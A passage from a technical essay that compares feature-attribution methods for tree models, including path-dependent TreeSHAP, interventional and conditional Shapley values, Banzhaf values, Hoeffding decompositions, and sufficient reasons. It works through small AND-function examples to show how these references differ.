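Only path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the two trees the same scores. But it also gives x2 a score of −0.125 at (0, 0) in tree A, which never tests x2 for that input. Despite its name, the method uses branches that the input does not follow, so one cannot defend it as a report of what the tree executes.

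The agreement between the trees disappears when the features depend on each other. Suppose 40 per cent of the training rows are (1, 1), 10 per cent are (1, 0), 20 per cent are (0, 1) and 30 per cent are (0, 0). Then x1 equals 1 in 50 per cent of the rows and x2 equals 1 in 60 per cent. Both trees still compute AND, with an average output of 0.4. To explain the input (1, 1), we need the value function for each set of known features.

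If only x1 is known, the calculation for tree A follows the branch x1 = 1, which contains half of the rows, and averages over x2. In that branch, 0.4 / 0.5 = 80 per cent of the rows have x2 = 1, so the result is 0.8. If only x2 is known, the calculation averages over x1 at the root. Half of the rows go to the leaf with value 0, and the other half go to the split on x2, where the known value leads to 1, so the result is 0.5.

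Tree B splits on x2 first. If only x2 is known, the tree follows the branch x2 = 1, where 0.4 / 0.6 = 66.7 per cent of the rows have x1 = 1, so the result is 0.667. If only x1 is known, 40 per cent of the rows go to the leaf with value 0 and 60 per cent go to a split that leads to 1, so the result is 0.6.

| Known features | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
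| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two possible orders gives the scores:

Tree A, x1: [(0.8 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.5)] / 2 = 0.45

Tree A, x2: [(0.5 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.8)] / 2 = 0.15

Tree B, x1: [(0.6 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.667)] / 2 = 0.267

Tree B, x2: [(0.667 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.6)] / 2 = 0.333

Trees A and B represent the same function, and the data and the input are also the same, but x1 is three times as important as x2 in tree A and less important than x2 in tree B.

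The difference comes from the row counts stored in the tree. In tree A, the split on x2 sits below the split on x1, so its counts include only rows with x1 = 1, and knowing x1 changes the estimate for x2. The counts at the root include all rows, so knowing x2 does not change the estimate for x1, even though the two features are correlated. Tree B splits on x2 first, so the reverse is true. The method uses conditional probabilities for features low in the tree and overall probabilities for features near the root.

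Path scores also change on these data, to (0.4, 0.2) in tree A and (0.333, 0.267) in tree B, so x1 now ranks first in both trees. Averaging over all orders can therefore make the ranking more dependent on the tree's structure, as it does here.

### How general the problem is

Implementation invariance requires that two models computing the same function receive the same attribution. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that path-dependent TreeSHAP violates this requirement and notes that path scores do too. When the features are independent, the path-dependent value function reduces to one that depends only on the function and the data, which is why trees A and B agreed in that case. The paper also shows that with dependent features, the path-dependent value function need not approach either of the two standard ones, interventional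 or conditional, however large the dataset.

Filom and colleagues constructed their example so that a learning algorithm could plausibly build either of two trees for the same function. The function returns 2.03 if x2 is negative. If x2 is positive, it returns 1 for negative x1 and 2 for positive x1. One tree splits on x2 first and the other on x1 first. Both first splits reduce impurity by nearly the same amount, so small differences in the sample could decide which tree the algorithm builds. For inputs with negative x1 and positive x2, which make up 27 per cent of the data, the two trees rank the features in opposite orders. The scores, calculated from the stated probabilities, are about (−0.49, −0.25) for the tree that starts with x2 and (−0.29, −0.45) for the one that starts with x1.

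Even the sign of a score can change. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, describe two trees with the same four leaves, of which two have the value 10 and two have the value −5. The leaf for the input they explain has the value 10 and contains 20 per cent of the data. The other leaf with value 10 contains 60 per cent, and each leaf with value −5 contains 10 per cent. The average output is 7. For the tree that splits on x1 first, the value function gives 5 when only x1 is known and −0.5 when only x2 is known, so x1 scores

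[(5 − 7) + (10 − (−0.5))] / 2 = 4.25

For the tree that splits on x2 first, the two middle values swap, and x1 scores [(−0.5 − 7) + (10 − 5)] / 2 = −1.25. A user would conclude from this tree that x1 lowered the prediction and from the other that x1 raised it. Liu and colleagues prove that more data from the same distribution would not remove this disagreement. Interventional Shapley values give x1 a score of 1.5 in both trees.

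These are constructed cases, and the effect in real models could be small. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost models on 96 datasets and split each model's output into single-feature effects and interactions, once with the path-dependent value function and once with the interventional one. In 33 datasets, the average size of at least one leading effect differed by more than 30 per cent. For California house prices, the path-dependent calculation made the effect of latitude 43 per cent smaller. Estimating the interventional version from only 50 rows produced errors above 30 per cent in 18 datasets, so the choice of value function often mattered more than using a very small sample. The comparison shows that the path-dependent averages are often far from values that ignore the tree's structure, but it does not measure how much the scores of two equivalent trees would differ.

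This problem is smaller in large random ensembles. If a forest contains as many copies of tree A as of tree B, its path scores at (1, 1) average to 0.375 for each feature when the data are independent. Lundberg and colleagues prove a general version for binary features: with infinitely many fully grown trees that choose their splits at random, path scores equal Shapley values based on conditional expectations. Sutera and colleagues prove a similar result for Local MDI, with Shapley values that divide up the reduction in uncertainty. They also compared path scores, Local MDI and TreeSHAP on forests of 1,000 heavily randomised trees trained to recognise digits, and the average correlation between the absolute scores stayed close to 1. These results are reassuring for such forests, but ordinary boosted trees are neither random nor fully grown, and a single tree has no others to average with.

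Faster or more accurate algorithms do not remove the dependence on tree structure, because it comes from the value function. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, offer a Shapley algorithm whose numerical error can be up to 10^15 times smaller than that of an earlier fast method. They consider the interventional value function unreliable because it evaluates the model on unrealistic combinations of features, so they keep the path-dependent one, which they call a "convenient approximation" of the conditional distribution. For trees A and B, a more accurate calculation would still return 0.45 and 0.267 for x1, only with more correct digits. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, use a closely related numerical technique but apply it mainly to the interventional value function, which removes the dependence on tree structure.

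### Whether a reference may depend on structure

A defender of structural scores can reject implementation invariance by arguing that trees which work differently should receive different explanations. The difference can matter in practice, for example when x1 and x2 are the results of two medical tests. A clinic that uses tree A can skip the test for x2 if x1 is 0, and a clinic that uses tree B can skip the test for x1 if x2 is 0. An explanation that treats x1 and x2 alike at (0, 0) omits this difference.

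This defence justifies the list of features on the path and the order in which the tree tests them, but it does not justify the scores. To make a prediction, a tree compares feature values with thresholds and returns a leaf value. It never uses the node averages from which path scores are calculated, or the row counts that path-dependent TreeSHAP uses. If we keep tree A fixed and change only the data that supply the averages, its path scores at (1, 1) are (0.25, 0.5) for the independent data and (0.4, 0.2) for the dependent data. The ranking of the two features reverses, although the tree executes the same steps. Counting splits avoids this problem, but it treats all splits as equally important, and that convention does not come from the tree's mechanism either. The defence is weaker still for ensembles, where a prediction combines hundreds of paths. Lundberg and colleagues consider a report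 of the decision path unhelpful for such models.

Path scores raise a further difficulty as a benchmark for LIME or KernelSHAP, which use only a model's outputs. Trees A and B have the same outputs, so these methods must return the same explanation for both, given the same data and random seed. But at (0, 0) the path scores are (−0.25, 0) for one tree and (0, −0.25) for the other, so no such method can match both. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage acknowledge that path scores may be a biased benchmark for methods without access to the tree's internals. They still hold that an accurate method should find the features on the path, but their own count gives (1, 0) for tree A and (0, 1) for tree B, so a method that uses only outputs cannot match both counts either.

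## Scores computed from the function the tree represents

A reference that gives trees A and B the same scores must be computed from the function they both represent rather than the order of their splits. Shapley values are the most common choice, although the term refers to several different sets of scores.

### Shapley values and the equal split

If v(S) is the output when only the features in a set S are known, the Shapley value of feature j among M features is

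φ_j = Σ_S [|S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum is over every set S of features that excludes j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j, so the sum is an average over all orderings.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. The null-player axiom requires a score of 0 for a feature that never changes v. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that always change v by the same amount. Linearity requires the scores for a sum of two value functions to equal the sums of their scores. Lundberg and colleagues derive the same formula from three properties. Path scores lack one of these, consistency, which requires that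 a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are known.

The proof from the four axioms also shows how the scores divide interactions among features. Any value function is a constant plus a sum of effects, each of which appears only when every feature in some group is known. Features outside the group never change that effect, so they score 0 for it. Features inside the group are interchangeable, so they score the same, and efficiency gives each of the k features 1/k of the effect. By linearity, these shares add up, so each feature receives its own effect, half of every interaction with one other feature, a third of every interaction with two others, and so on. With independent features, the 0.375 that each feature scored at (1, 1) is its own 0.25 plus half of the joint 0.25.

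The equal split remains a convention, because accepting the axioms is a choice. Lundberg and colleagues ran a user study with 12 scenarios based on simple models. Methods based on Shapley values matched people's consensus explanations in all 12, and path scores did not. This gives the equal split some support, but it is evidence about how people like to share credit, which does not affect a tree's output.

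*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) shows that partial dependence and permutation importance combine the same effects by different rules. Partial dependence, which averages the output with one feature held fixed, leaves out interactions. Permutation importance, with its sign reversed to match the other methods, gives each feature the full value of every interaction it is part of.

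| Rule for interactions | Scores at (1, 1) | Scores at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out (partial dependence) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, −0.25) |
| Split them equally (Shapley) | (0.375, 0.375) | (0.125, −0.375) |
| Give each feature the whole (permutation) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |

At (1, 0), x1 matters as much as x2, a third as much, or not at all, depending on the rule. All three rows are exact calculations for the same function and data, so anyone using one rule as the reference would count correct results from the others as errors. The rules also give different results on real models. In a random forest that predicts bicycle rentals, Laberge and colleagues found that the working-day feature ranked second by permutation importance and fourth by Shapley values over the whole dataset, while partial dependence gave it no importance.

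### Why trees allow an exact calculation

The formula requires the value of every set of features, and 30 features have more than a billion sets. With trees, we can avoid computing all of these values because the scores are linear. An ensemble's scores are the sums of its trees' scores. If unknown features take their values from background rows, we can also explain the input against one row at a time and average the results. The calculation is short for the input (1, 1) and four equally common background rows.

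| Background row | Features that must change to raise the output to 1 | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | none | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | x2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | x1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.375 | 0.375 |

A larger tree needs one such comparison per leaf, with no loop over feature sets. Suppose that reaching a leaf with value c requires a features to take their values from the explained input and b others to take theirs from the background row, while any remaining conditions hold either way. From this leaf, each of the a features scores c·(a − 1)!·b! / (a + b)!, and each of the b features scores −c·a!·(b − 1)! / (a + b)!.

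The running time of Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm grows with the number of trees, leaves and background rows. Users therefore keep the background small (the software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows), which introduces sampling error. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* presents an algorithm that avoids this trade-off for CatBoost, whose trees apply the same test at every node on a given level. The algorithm uses the whole training set to compute a table of scores for every leaf in advance, then looks up the scores when explaining a prediction. For trees in general, *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* describes an earlier preprocessing method that reduces the computation needed to explain n predictions against m background rows from the order of m·n to m + n.

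The shortcut depends on the output being a sum over trees. If the output is the ensemble's predicted class, we can't treat the trees separately. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that the exact calculation is then as hard as counting the inputs that the ensemble assigns to a class, even if the features are independent. The paper's algorithm goes through every combination of one path from each tree, up to m^k for k trees with m leaves each. An evaluator can therefore compute exact references for a boosted classifier's log odds, but generally not for its final class.

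### Interventional and conditional values

Researchers call scores calculated from background rows in this way interventional, or marginal, Shapley values. They remain well defined when features depend on each other. In the dependent data used earlier, the rows (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) have shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If we weight the table's rows by these shares, the scores at (1, 1) are

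x1: 0.2·1 + 0.3·0.5 = 0.35

x2: 0.1·1 + 0.3·0.5 = 0.25

Conditional values, also called observational, average only over the rows that share the known feature values. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, these averages are the 0.8 and 0.667 calculated earlier. The scores become

x1: [(0.8 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.667)] / 2 = 0.367

x2: [(0.667 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.8)] / 2 = 0.233

Interventional and conditional values both depend only on the function and the data, so trees A and B receive the same scores, unlike with path-dependent TreeSHAP. An interventional value measures how the output responds when we set a feature and let the others vary as they do overall, while a conditional value measures how much learning the feature's value would change our forecast of the output.

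The difference is clearest for a model that ignores a feature. For f = x1 on the same data, again at (1, 1), the interventional scores are 0.5 and 0, while the conditional scores are 0.417 and 0.083. The unused feature x2 gets a nonzero conditional score because x2 = 1 makes x1 = 1 more likely. Critics see this as a serious fault, and for some uses it plainly is. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* points out that American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision, and a feature the model does not use can hardly be one of them.

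Interventional values have the opposite weakness, because they rely on the model's predictions for unrealistic combinations of features. Bénard points out that a tree ensemble may be very inaccurate there. In the running example, setting x1 to 1 and drawing x2 from all rows gives the combination (1, 0) a weight of 40 per cent, although it makes up only 20 per cent of the rows with x1 = 1. If x1 and x2 were always equal, the models f = x1 and f = x2 would agree on every real row and have the same conditional scores, but interventional scores would give all the credit to x1 in the first model and to x2 in the second.

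The objection to conditional values seems more serious for a reference explanation than the objection to interventional values. A reference explanation is meant to describe the trained model, and a tree has a definite output for a rare combination of feature values whether or not that output is accurate. Conditional values are also much harder to obtain, because an evaluator has to estimate the distribution of the unknown features for every set of known ones, and in continuous data hardly any rows share the same known values. With interventional values, however, some scores will depend heavily on outputs that no real applicant would ever receive.

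The decision path does not determine interventional values either. With independent features, tree A sends (0, 0) and (0, 1) to the same leaf after a single test, but the scores are (−0.125, −0.125) for the first input and (−0.375, 0.125) for the second. Two applicants can therefore follow the same path, receive the same prediction, and need different reference explanations.

### Banzhaf values

Banzhaf values use the same value functions but average over sets of features instead of orders:

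β_j = (1 / 2^(M−1)) · Σ_S [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Banzhaf values weight every set of other features equally, whereas Shapley values give more weight to very small and very large sets than to those in between. The two formulas agree for two features but differ for three. For the AND of three independent, evenly split features, all equal to 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.292 and a Banzhaf value of 0.281. Both methods split two-way interactions equally, but Banzhaf values give each feature only a quarter of a three-way interaction, leaving a quarter unassigned. The three Banzhaf values therefore sum to 0.844, although the prediction is 0.875 above average.

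In *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, Karczmarz, Mukherjee et al. (2021) prefer Banzhaf values to Shapley values for trees. They see no reason why the order in which we learn the features should matter, since a 40-year-old man is the same applicant whether we learn his age or his sex first. The choice made little difference to rankings in their experiments. The 20 most important features came in the same order on three of four datasets, and the top-ten rankings for single predictions usually differed by at most one swap. A benchmark that scores methods by rank correlation could probably use either, but one that compares the sizes of scores would have to choose between them.

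Karczmarz and colleagues also found that rounding errors can change an "exact" Shapley ranking. Different implementations disagreed about the order of the top ten features in a model with trees of depth 4, and in an artificial example errors dominated the results at a depth of about 50. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, reduce such errors by using a link between Shapley and Banzhaf values. In the three-feature AND, if each of the other two features is known with probability p, the expected effect of learning the remaining feature is (1 + p)² / 8. At p = 1/2 this equals the Banzhaf value, 0.281, and its average over all p from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value, 0.292.

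For any tree, this expected effect is a polynomial in p. Wettenstein and colleagues find that evaluating it at eight fixed points gives results as accurate as single-precision arithmetic allows. Their program ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as the earlier TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, and XGBoost's developers have merged it into their library. But it computes path-dependent values, so its scores still depend on the order of the splits.

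### Keeping interactions in the reference

An evaluator can avoid the sharing rule by reporting interactions as separate terms. A functional decomposition writes the model as

f(x) = Σ_S f_S(x_S)

with one term for every set of features, including a constant for the empty set. The formula alone does not determine the terms. We can write x1·x2 as a single interaction or, as in the earlier expansion, as a constant, two single-feature terms and a joint term. For independent features, one condition makes the decomposition unique: every term except the constant must average to zero over each of its own features, whatever the values of its others. The single term x1·x2 fails this test, because its average over x1 is x2/2, which is an effect of x2 alone and belongs in a separate term.

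When features are dependent, there are several reasonable conditions to place on the terms of a decomposition. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that every value function of the usual kind determines its own decomposition. For two features, the joint term is v(both) − v(x1) − v(x2) + v(none). Choosing between interventional and conditional values therefore means choosing a definition of interaction. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) starts instead from a condition on the terms, which leads to partial dependence and interventional Shapley values.

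The Hoeffding decomposition uses the actual joint distribution instead. Each term must average to zero among the rows that share the values of any smaller set of its features. In the running example, this means that the joint term h must average to zero in each row and column of the two-by-two table of inputs:

0.4·h(1,1) + 0.1·h(1,0) = 0

0.4·h(1,1) + 0.2·h(0,1) = 0

0.2·h(0,1) + 0.3·h(0,0) = 0

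So h(1,0) = −4h(1,1), h(0,1) = −2h(1,1), and h(0,0) = (4/3)h(1,1). The function minus h must be additive, so h(1,1) − h(1,0) − h(0,1) + h(0,0) must equal the same combination of outputs, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. This gives h(1,1) = 1 / (1 + 4 + 2 + 4/3) = 0.12. The table compares the three decompositions at (1, 1), where the output is 0.6 above average.

| Decomposition | x1 alone | x2 alone | Joint term | Scores after an equal split |
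|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | (0.35, 0.25) |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.267 | −0.067 | (0.367, 0.233) |
| Hoeffding | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.12 | (0.38, 0.22) |

The interaction is half of the difference in one decomposition, a fifth in the Hoeffding decomposition and slightly negative in the conditional one. If the interaction is split equally between the two features, their scores differ much less across the decompositions. In this example, then, a reference that keeps interactions separate is more sensitive to the choice of definition than one that divides them. The Hoeffding interaction is small because x1 = 1 makes x2 = 1 likely, and much of the output can therefore be attributed to x1 alone. The conditional interaction is negative because the two features carry overlapping information.

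The Hoeffding decomposition gives no terms to features that the model ignores, which is an advantage over conditional values. It is unique if every combination of feature values can occur. If x1 and x2 were always equal, AND would equal x1, x2 and their average on every row, and the data would give no reason to choose one of these descriptions over the others.

### TreeHFD

Statisticians have long known the Hoeffding decomposition but had no practical way to calculate it without knowing the distribution of the data. Bénard's TreeHFD algorithm estimates it for a tree ensemble from a sample. For each tree, it cuts the input space into a grid at all the tree's thresholds on each feature. It assumes that every term is constant within each cell, so the unknowns are a finite list of numbers. It then solves a least-squares problem to find the numbers that best reproduce the tree's outputs on the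 sample while keeping the required averages close to zero. The solutions for the trees add up to a decomposition of the ensemble.

To keep the problem small, the algorithm considers only groups of features that occur together on some path, and by default only groups of at most two. Its running time is proportional to the number of rows but can grow exponentially with depth, so Bénard prunes the deep trees of random forests before decomposing them. The terms then describe the pruned trees, which is a drawback for a reference. Another difficulty is that the algorithm fills cells that contain no data with the value of a neighbouring cell, which is a guess about combinations of feature values that the data don't cover.

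Bénard tested TreeHFD on six normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. The target was sin(2π·x1) + x1·x2 + x3·x4 plus noise, and the model was an XGBoost ensemble of 100 trees trained on 5,000 rows. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated terms. The TreeSHAP results use the path-dependent version with interactions, and glex implements the method of *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*.

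| Method | Decomposition used as the target | x1 | x2 | x1 with x2 | x3 with x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeHFD | Hoeffding | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| TreeSHAP | Hoeffding | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| TreeSHAP | interventional | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| TreeSHAP | conditional | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| glex | interventional | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

TreeHFD and glex each come close to the decomposition they are designed to estimate. TreeSHAP does not come close to either of the standard Shapley decompositions, and for most terms it is nearer to the Hoeffding one. When the data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 rows, TreeHFD's total error fell from 0.55 to 0.14, while TreeSHAP's stayed near 1.2. Bénard calculated the targets from the formula that generated the data rather than from the trained XGBoost model, which explained 90 per cent of the variance, so the errors include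 whatever the model did not learn. But every method was applied to the same kind of model, so this cannot account for the large differences between them.

On real data, Bénard measured how strongly each interaction term correlated with the single-feature terms of the same features. In a Hoeffding decomposition these correlations are zero. Across the seven datasets with figures for both methods, the largest correlation ranged from 0.003 to 0.07 for TreeHFD and from 0.13 to 0.85 for TreeSHAP. For California house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude accounted for 16 per cent of the variance in the model's output according to TreeSHAP and 4 per cent according to TreeHFD. The correlations show that TreeHFD does what it was designed to do, but they do not show that its definition of an interaction is the right one, since TreeSHAP was not designed to produce zero correlation.

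A Hoeffding reference reflects the data as well as the model. In Bénard's test, the product x1·x2 gives each feature its own effect, 0.4·(x² − 1), only because the features are correlated. If they were independent, the product would be a pure interaction. TreeHFD's result can also depend, to a smaller extent, on the trees, because it averages the data distribution within each tree's grid.

### Shapley interactions

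Shapley interaction values extend Shapley values to groups of features. For a pair i and j, the basic quantity is the average of v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) over the sets T of other features, with weights like those in the Shapley formula. In *Beyond TreeSHAP*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues compute these values for groups of any size in a single pass through each tree, using the path-dependent value function. In one of their examples, TreeSHAP gives the latitude of a Californian house a positive score. When they also score pairs, most of that score moves to the pair of latitude and longitude, so the model was responding to the exact location.

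An explanation that stops at pairs again needs a sharing rule, because it must assign larger interactions to the terms it keeps. In the three-feature AND, the effect is 0.125 for each feature, each pair and the full group. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values, with n = 2, give each feature 0.104 and each pair 0.188. The Shapley-Taylor index, another that Muschalik and colleagues discuss, gives each feature 0.125 and each pair 0.167. Both sets add up to 0.875. The indices agree only if the explanation keeps interactions of every size, in which case they return the decomposition of the chosen value function.

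How much this matters depends on the model. In Bénard's XGBoost models, single features and pairs reproduced nearly all of the output, but Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest trained to classify incomes relied on interactions among very many features. Forests usually have deeper trees than boosted models, which may explain part of the difference. The two papers also use different decompositions. Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it was. Wettenstein and colleagues report that their method finds pairwise interactions 3.8 to 58 times as fast as TreeSHAP, and interactions among larger groups up to 1,200 times as fast as Muschalik and colleagues' algorithm.

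### Regions where the model is nearly additive

Laberge and colleagues try to remove the interactions instead of dividing or listing them. A model can be far from additive overall but additive in parts of the input space. Their example is a function that returns x0 if x1 is at least 0 and x2 otherwise. Over the whole space, partial dependence, Shapley values and permutation importance disagree strongly about x1. Within each half, the function uses a single feature and the methods agree.

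Their method, FD-Trees, finds such regions by growing a small extra tree. At each node, it tries different splits and keeps the one that leaves the model closest to a sum of single-feature effects on both sides. The evaluator then explains each prediction using only background rows from the same region. Laberge and colleagues trained 60 random forests and boosted models on six datasets and fitted FD-Trees with depths of 1 to 3, using samples of 600 rows.

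The regions reduced disagreement between the three methods more than random regions did, and more than the regions of an ordinary regression tree fitted to the model's output. Scale alone could reduce disagreement, because explanations shrink in small regions and smaller scores disagree less in absolute terms. But the ordinary tree shrank the explanations most and did not reduce disagreement as much, so the gain was not just an effect of scale. In random forests that predict income, every FD-Tree split first on whether a person was married, and after that split the partial dependence and Shapley values for age and education were much closer.

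Regional scores are less suitable as a reference, because they depend on the choice of regions. The function AND becomes additive after a split on x1, since the output is x2 on one side and 0 on the other. With independent features, the scores at (1, 1) are then (0, 0.5), because x1 no longer varies within the region. A split on x2 also makes the function additive, but gives (0.5, 0). The two possible FD-Trees are trees A and B, so the scores again depend on split order. If we kept splitting until each region was a leaf of the original model, every score would be 0 and the description of the region would contain the entire explanation.

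### Choosing among the candidates

A benchmark needs a reference that is unique, computable and comparable with the output of a method that returns one number per feature. Ideally, the reference would also not depend on the data, because its purpose is to describe the model.

| Reference | What it needs to be unique | Computation for tree ensembles | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley | a background dataset | exact for summed outputs | one number per feature |
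| Conditional Shapley | the joint distribution | requires difficult estimates | one number per feature |
| Interventional Banzhaf | a background dataset | exact for summed outputs | one number per feature, without a fixed total |
| Hoeffding decomposition | a joint distribution in which every combination can occur | estimated by TreeHFD, costly for deep trees | a term for each group of features |
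| Shapley interactions up to a fixed size | a value function and an index | exact with path-dependent values, slower for larger groups | scores for features and groups |
| Regional scores | a set of regions and a background | fast, from a sample | one number per feature, plus a region |

None of these scores is independent of the data. An evaluator could replace the background dataset with a single baseline point, but the scores would then depend on that point. For example, the Shapley values at (1, 1) are (0.5, 0.5) with a baseline of (0, 0) but (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0). Some references keep interactions as separate terms, but LIME and KernelSHAP return nothing to compare with those terms. To score such methods, the evaluator still has to divide the interactions among the features.

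Interventional Shapley values are best on practical grounds because they are the same for equivalent trees, give zero to unused features, and can be computed exactly. But using them means choosing a background dataset, an output scale and an equal split of interactions, and other choices could lead to a different reference that is just as defensible.

A more cautious evaluator could use a reference only where the choice of sharing rule hardly changes the scores. Laberge and colleagues argue that partial dependence, Shapley values and permutation importance are trustworthy only when they agree, which happens when interactions are absent or weak. Restricting a benchmark to such predictions would make the reference much harder to dispute, but it would also remove the predictions that make trees a harder test than additive models.

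### Grading SHAP against Shapley values

A benchmark that uses interventional Shapley values as its reference is circular when it compares KernelSHAP with other kinds of method. KernelSHAP estimates these values, so with the same background and enough samples its error falls to zero on any model. LIME's error does not, because LIME fits a linear model near the input. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that Shapley values, contrary to popular belief, involve no such local approximation. If KernelSHAP scored best, the result would therefore confirm that it estimates Shapley values, as it was designed to do, but would not show whether Shapley values are the right explanation.

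The axioms, rather than KernelSHAP, can justify the reference's sharing rule, but they apply to any value function and so don't determine which one to use. Users of LIME or permutation importance also need not accept efficiency or symmetry, so the argument for the axioms has to come from outside the benchmark. If the evaluator switched to the Hoeffding decomposition with an equal split, a perfect KernelSHAP calculation would differ from the reference by 0.03 for each feature in the running example.

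The circularity does no harm if the purpose is to check an approximation. Lundberg and colleagues computed exact interventional values for a kidney-disease model with 333 features, using the average of the data as the only background point. They then measured how far the estimates from KernelSHAP and IME, another sampling method for Shapley values, were from the exact scores as the number of samples grew. All the methods aimed at the same quantity, so any difference was estimation error. Precise sampling estimates for the whole dataset would have taken almost two days of processor time, and interaction values more than three years.

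Such a check is valid only if the exact and approximate calculations use the same value function, background and output scale. The value functions are easy to mismatch because "TreeSHAP" can mean either interventional or path-dependent values, and XGBoost's built-in function returns the path-dependent ones. On the dependent data, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives tree A scores of (0.45, 0.15) at (1, 1). If KernelSHAP returned the exact interventional values of (0.35, 0.25), an evaluator who checked them against the path-dependent scores would wrongly report an error of 0.1 for each feature.

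## Logical reasons as the reference

A reference explanation can also be a set of features instead of a list of numbers. For the input (0, 0), either x1 = 0 or x2 = 0 alone is enough to make trees A and B output 0. We can prove this from the trees without choosing a baseline, a background dataset or a rule for dividing interactions.

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation or PI-explanation, is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and that no longer does so if any value is removed from the set. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise.

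To find the sufficient reasons for a single tree's output, we take every leaf with a different output and list the features whose values keep the input out of that leaf. A sufficient reason includes at least one feature from every list and no feature that it could do without. At (0, 0), the only leaf with output 1 requires x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, so there is one list, {x1, x2}, and each feature is a sufficient reason by itself. At (1, 0), the list contains only x2, so x1 is irrelevant. The Shapley values in the table assume that the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

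| Input | Output | Sufficient reasons | Irrelevant | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | {x1 = 1, x2 = 1} | none | (0.375, 0.375) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | {x2 = 0} | x1 | (0.125, −0.375) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | {x1 = 0} | x2 | (−0.375, 0.125) |
| (0, 0) | 0 | {x1 = 0} and {x2 = 0} | none | (−0.125, −0.125) |

Trees A and B have the same sufficient reasons, because the definition depends only on the outputs.

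### Redundant conditions in decision paths

A decision path also guarantees its output, but it can contain unnecessary conditions. For (1, 0), the path through tree A tests x1 = 1 and then x2 = 0, although x2 = 0 alone guarantees the output. A path can also omit a reason. For (0, 0), the path contains only x1 = 0, although x2 = 0 also guarantees the output. A benchmark that used the path's features as the correct set would therefore include an irrelevant feature for (1, 0) and omit a relevant one for (0, 0).

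Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, prove that the number of unnecessary features on a path can be arbitrarily large. Their function groups the features into pairs and outputs 1 if both features of any pair equal 1. If the last pair is (1, 1) and every earlier pair is (1, 0), the path tests all n features, although the last two alone are a sufficient reason. This happens even though removing any node from the tree would change its outputs.

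They also examined trees from two learning programs. In trees from Interpretable AI, which optimises the whole tree, an average of 32.1 per cent of paths were redundant. In trees from ITI, which builds trees greedily, the average was 46.9 per cent. The average share of unnecessary conditions in redundant paths ranged from 9 to 65 per cent across datasets. Better learning algorithms are unlikely to solve this. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without redundant paths, and find redundancy even in trees optimised to be sparse.

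### Counterexamples to Shapley values

At (1, 0), x1 is irrelevant but has a Shapley value of 0.125. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) presents such conflicts as evidence that Shapley values mislead. One of its examples is a function that returns x2 if x1 is 1 and x3 if x1 is 0, with all inputs equally likely. A natural tree for this function splits on x1 first. At (1, 0, 1), the only sufficient reason is x1 = 1 with x2 = 0. The tree never tests x3 for this input, yet x3 has a Shapley value of 0.125.

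The opposite conflict occurs at (1, 1, 1). The reasons are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, so x1 is relevant, but its Shapley value is 0 because its contributions cancel. Learning x1 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 when only x2 is known, and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5 when only x3 is known. Learning x1 first or last does not change the average.

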